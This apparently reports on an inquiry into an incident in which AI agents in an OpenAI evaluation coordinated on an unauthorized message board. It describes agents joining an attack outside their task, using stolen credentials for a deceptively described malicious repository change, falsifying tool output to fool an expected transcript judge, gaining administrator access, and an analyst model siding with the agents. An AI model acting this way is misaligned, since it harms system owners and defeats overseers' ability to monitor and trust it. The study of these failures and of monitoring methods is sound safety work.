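An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsified tool output. The investigators found it while following up on that sweep's results, then wrote a new sweep to look for it.

### Sorting the messages

The copy of the message board had about 1.2 million entries, mostly because the agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators and their analysis agents wrote text patterns that identified 5,855 files and sorted about 71,000 of the other entries into types such as questions, results and coordination. About 82,000 remained unsorted, and the investigators think most of those were also pieces of files.

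A text pattern can match a question but can't identify its purpose, and people also had trouble interpreting what they read. The word PHASEONE kept appearing on the board, and the investigators thought it was a phase of some large project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

To recover the context, the investigators went back to the transcripts. For each context window, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and summarized what they meant at that point in the run. The investigators then matched what some agents wrote with what others read, which gave them about 110,000 messages. That is more than the agents sent, probably because it includes many failed attempts to post.

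An analysis agent then drew up 56 categories of work, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one of them. Terra seemed very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories. They did this work at the last minute and had no chance to check how much context Terra received with each message. The hour-by-hour charts of the agents' work depend on these labels.

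### A hundred random messages

At first the investigators didn't know how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered. On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcripts in which agents wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the analysis agent found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

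For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time found by searching for any use of the message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and analysis agents traced 93 of them to the exact action and six more to a likely author. If the tracing was right, with only one of the 100 unexplained, the investigators could be 95% confident that agents outside these transcripts wrote less than about 5% of the messages.

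The random sample was large enough to show that most of the record was missing, which even a careful reading of the first 285 transcripts would not have shown as clearly. Small random samples are unlikely to catch a single bad step, however.

The larger set changed the investigators' account of the incident. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said they worked out the agents' main projects only on the third visit. Before that, they knew that the agents had names and told one another to hold or go ahead, but they didn't know whether this had any effect or was a kind of play-acting. Greenblatt said they reached a decent understanding of several central points only on the last day.

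### What no single transcript showed

Many individual transcripts contained plain evidence of misconduct. Agents often stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. A judge reading just one of these transcripts could have raised an alarm.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. These monitors weren't running on the evaluation. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to make its monitoring catch more behaviour of this kind. But the agents were so open about their actions that even a weaker monitor might well have noticed.

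Working out what the agents were doing together was much harder. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. A judge reading one of those nine agents' transcripts might see only a request from another agent, with no sign of where it had started.

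In one project, agents tried to learn how the scorer worked. An agent proposed the idea on 9 July, and several others tried it. The coordinator read their reports and put three agents in charge of further attempts, one after another, and they recruited volunteers. On 11 July one volunteer, with help from at least half a dozen others, obtained part of the answer. It reached the message board only after the volunteer had submitted its own task and its run had ended, so even a judge that read the volunteer's transcript perfectly could not have known from it that the experiment had worked.

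To follow a project across runs, the investigators also needed the order of events, but the transcripts had no times for individual actions. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example in a tool's output, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but where known times were sparse, an estimate could be off by hours.

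They could use those times to tell copying from coincidence. Two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and the second apparently didn't know about the first. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after the second, and within minutes a different agent inspected it and copied the idea. Separate summaries of these runs would probably have shown only that each agent had a mailbox.

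People at OpenAI had also failed to connect separate pieces of evidence. One team saw an agent using a message board in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in the same system, but the leaders handling the outage didn't realize that agents were using the system to communicate. They rebuilt it, which erased the board, but agents set up a new one soon after the leaders restarted the evaluations.

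### An analyst that sided with the agents

GPT-5.6 Sol was not a neutral reader of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol itself. Nearly all the others were running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private repository on Hugging Face, and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's write-up didn't plainly call this malicious and deceptive, which the investigators considered substantially misleading. When they had a second analysis agent review the behaviour, it said the first might have overstated the concern, because the agent that proposed the change had approval from the message board and might have believed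 that the repository's owner agreed. The board's approval came from other agents that were also out of bounds.

A second opinion made the account worse here because both analysis agents made the same kind of mistake. Running more copies of one model reduces random errors, such as overlooking a line, but not errors that all the copies tend to make.

The analysis agents also made ordinary errors. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes.

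They also considered whether Sol might have misled them on purpose. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have detected one. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about such cooperation might have made it more likely to do so again. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the method was "completely not robust" to an analyst that tried to hide the most worrying findings.

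METR already had reason to be careful with this model. In June, METR (2026) found that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was scored. The technology news site eWEEK (2026) reported a figure of 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A model that cheats on tests won't necessarily lie about other agents' cheating, but it is an awkward choice for reporting it.

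The size of the bias is unknown, because the investigators report no comparison with a model from another developer. They suspected that it could make the agents' motives look better and their teamwork look more impressive than they were. A comparison would have been fairly cheap, since one pass over 100 transcripts of five million tokens each would cost $4,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price, or 1% of what the inquiry spent on Sol. OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own computers.

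### When the record itself is false

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool output that agents had deliberately falsified, so those parts don't show what the computer actually did. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize, partly because the agents discussed what they were doing in their reasoning, which they hadn't altered. The investigators could have missed subtler cases, but they think large-scale falsification is unlikely because they would have expected to see some medium-scale attempts too, and they found none.

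The agents falsified output because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a model would check their transcripts to see whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer actually checked only the final answer. Within four hours of setting up the board, the agents had a method that would produce the right answer to any task, so the scorer would have given them full marks for cheating. A judge that read the transcripts could have caught them, but expecting one gave them a reason to tamper with the transcripts.

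False entries matter more when a conclusion depends on many runs. If 7% of transcripts contain at least one, and an account of a project draws on ten transcripts chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is affected is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

With 30 transcripts, it is 89%. In this case the falsified entries were a few lines among millions of tokens, so they probably had little effect on the overall account. Agents that falsified more of their output could have badly corrupted the account.

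Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, often because the agent's working environment had restarted and wiped the latest part of the record, and some ended too early. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The copy of the board may also have been incomplete, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed, and they think it unlikely that anyone had changed the board much.

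Having two records helped because each could expose gaps in the other. A message on the board that no agent posts in any transcript suggests a missing transcript, and a posted message that isn't on the board suggests a deletion. Hugging Face had a third record. Its forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To hide something, an agent would have to make all the records agree, which is much harder than changing one. Ideally, at least one is stored where agents can't reach it.

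### Scope, access and independence

Critics have objected that OpenAI set the limits of an inquiry into its own conduct. OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from its last week. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and they gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. The inquiry also left out how training had produced this behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

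The investigators reply that they agreed with OpenAI in advance on seven questions and say clearly what they didn't examine. Six closely resemble questions METR had earlier proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh. This answers any suggestion that they hid the limits of their work, but not the complaint that its scope was too narrow.

Access was a second point of dispute. The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Transcripts can only show what the agents did under the conditions they had. Without the model, nobody could rerun the evaluation with one condition changed, for example with only solvable tasks, to see whether the agents still looked for ways to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR would also like experiments that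 remove parts of the training data and measure the effect on behaviour.

On the other hand, the original plan was for only two days, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when they reported gaps in the data. Most of what they learned came from those extra visits.

Critics also doubt that the report was independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from it and limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30. The investigators took no payment apart from the free model access, and they say they noted in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their claims. Readers can check little of this because OpenAI hasn't published the transcripts.

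Using Sol as the analyst also drew criticism. The investigators list it as a limitation and argue that they could not have done a similar inquiry in the time they had without AI. That is a convincing reason to use some model, but their report doesn't say whether they could have used one other than Sol.

### What a longer context window would have changed

Many of the transcripts were too long for a million-token window and had to be read in pieces. A ten-million-token window would probably have held most runs whole. That would have helped with the messages, which were hard to understand without the surrounding run, and with long chains of reasoning that began in one context window and ended in another.

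At five million tokens per transcript, the full set of 1,300 would fill 6,500 of today's context windows. If windows started doubling every four months again, as they did between 2021 and 2024, they would take more than four years to reach that size. Until then, as Greenblatt points out, a single analysis agent can read only a tiny fraction of such a set, and models may have trouble getting useful analysis from helper agents. A much larger window would reduce the need for helpers if the model could still find and connect the important information in it.

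A larger context window would not have fixed several of the worst problems. On the first visits, most of the relevant transcripts were missing from the set, so Sol would still have been reading the wrong selection. A larger window also could not have restored output that an agent had falsified. If reading agents' reasoning makes a model sympathetic to them, seeing more of it at once might even worsen that bias.

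The investigators themselves would have had just as little time. They could have asked for fewer pages of analysis, but then they would have relied even more on Sol to decide what was important.

Greenblatt, one of the investigators, has the impression that incidents like this are becoming harder to understand faster than better models are making them easier, though he thinks the inquiry got the overall story. One reason to expect this is that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. Among 1,200 agents there are about 720,000 pairs that could have worked together, and among 12,000 there are 72 million. Most pairs never communicate, but an investigator has to find out which ones did. Ten times as many agents produce roughly ten times as much text, which a larger context window or a bigger budget could handle, but about a hundred times as many possible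 connections to check.
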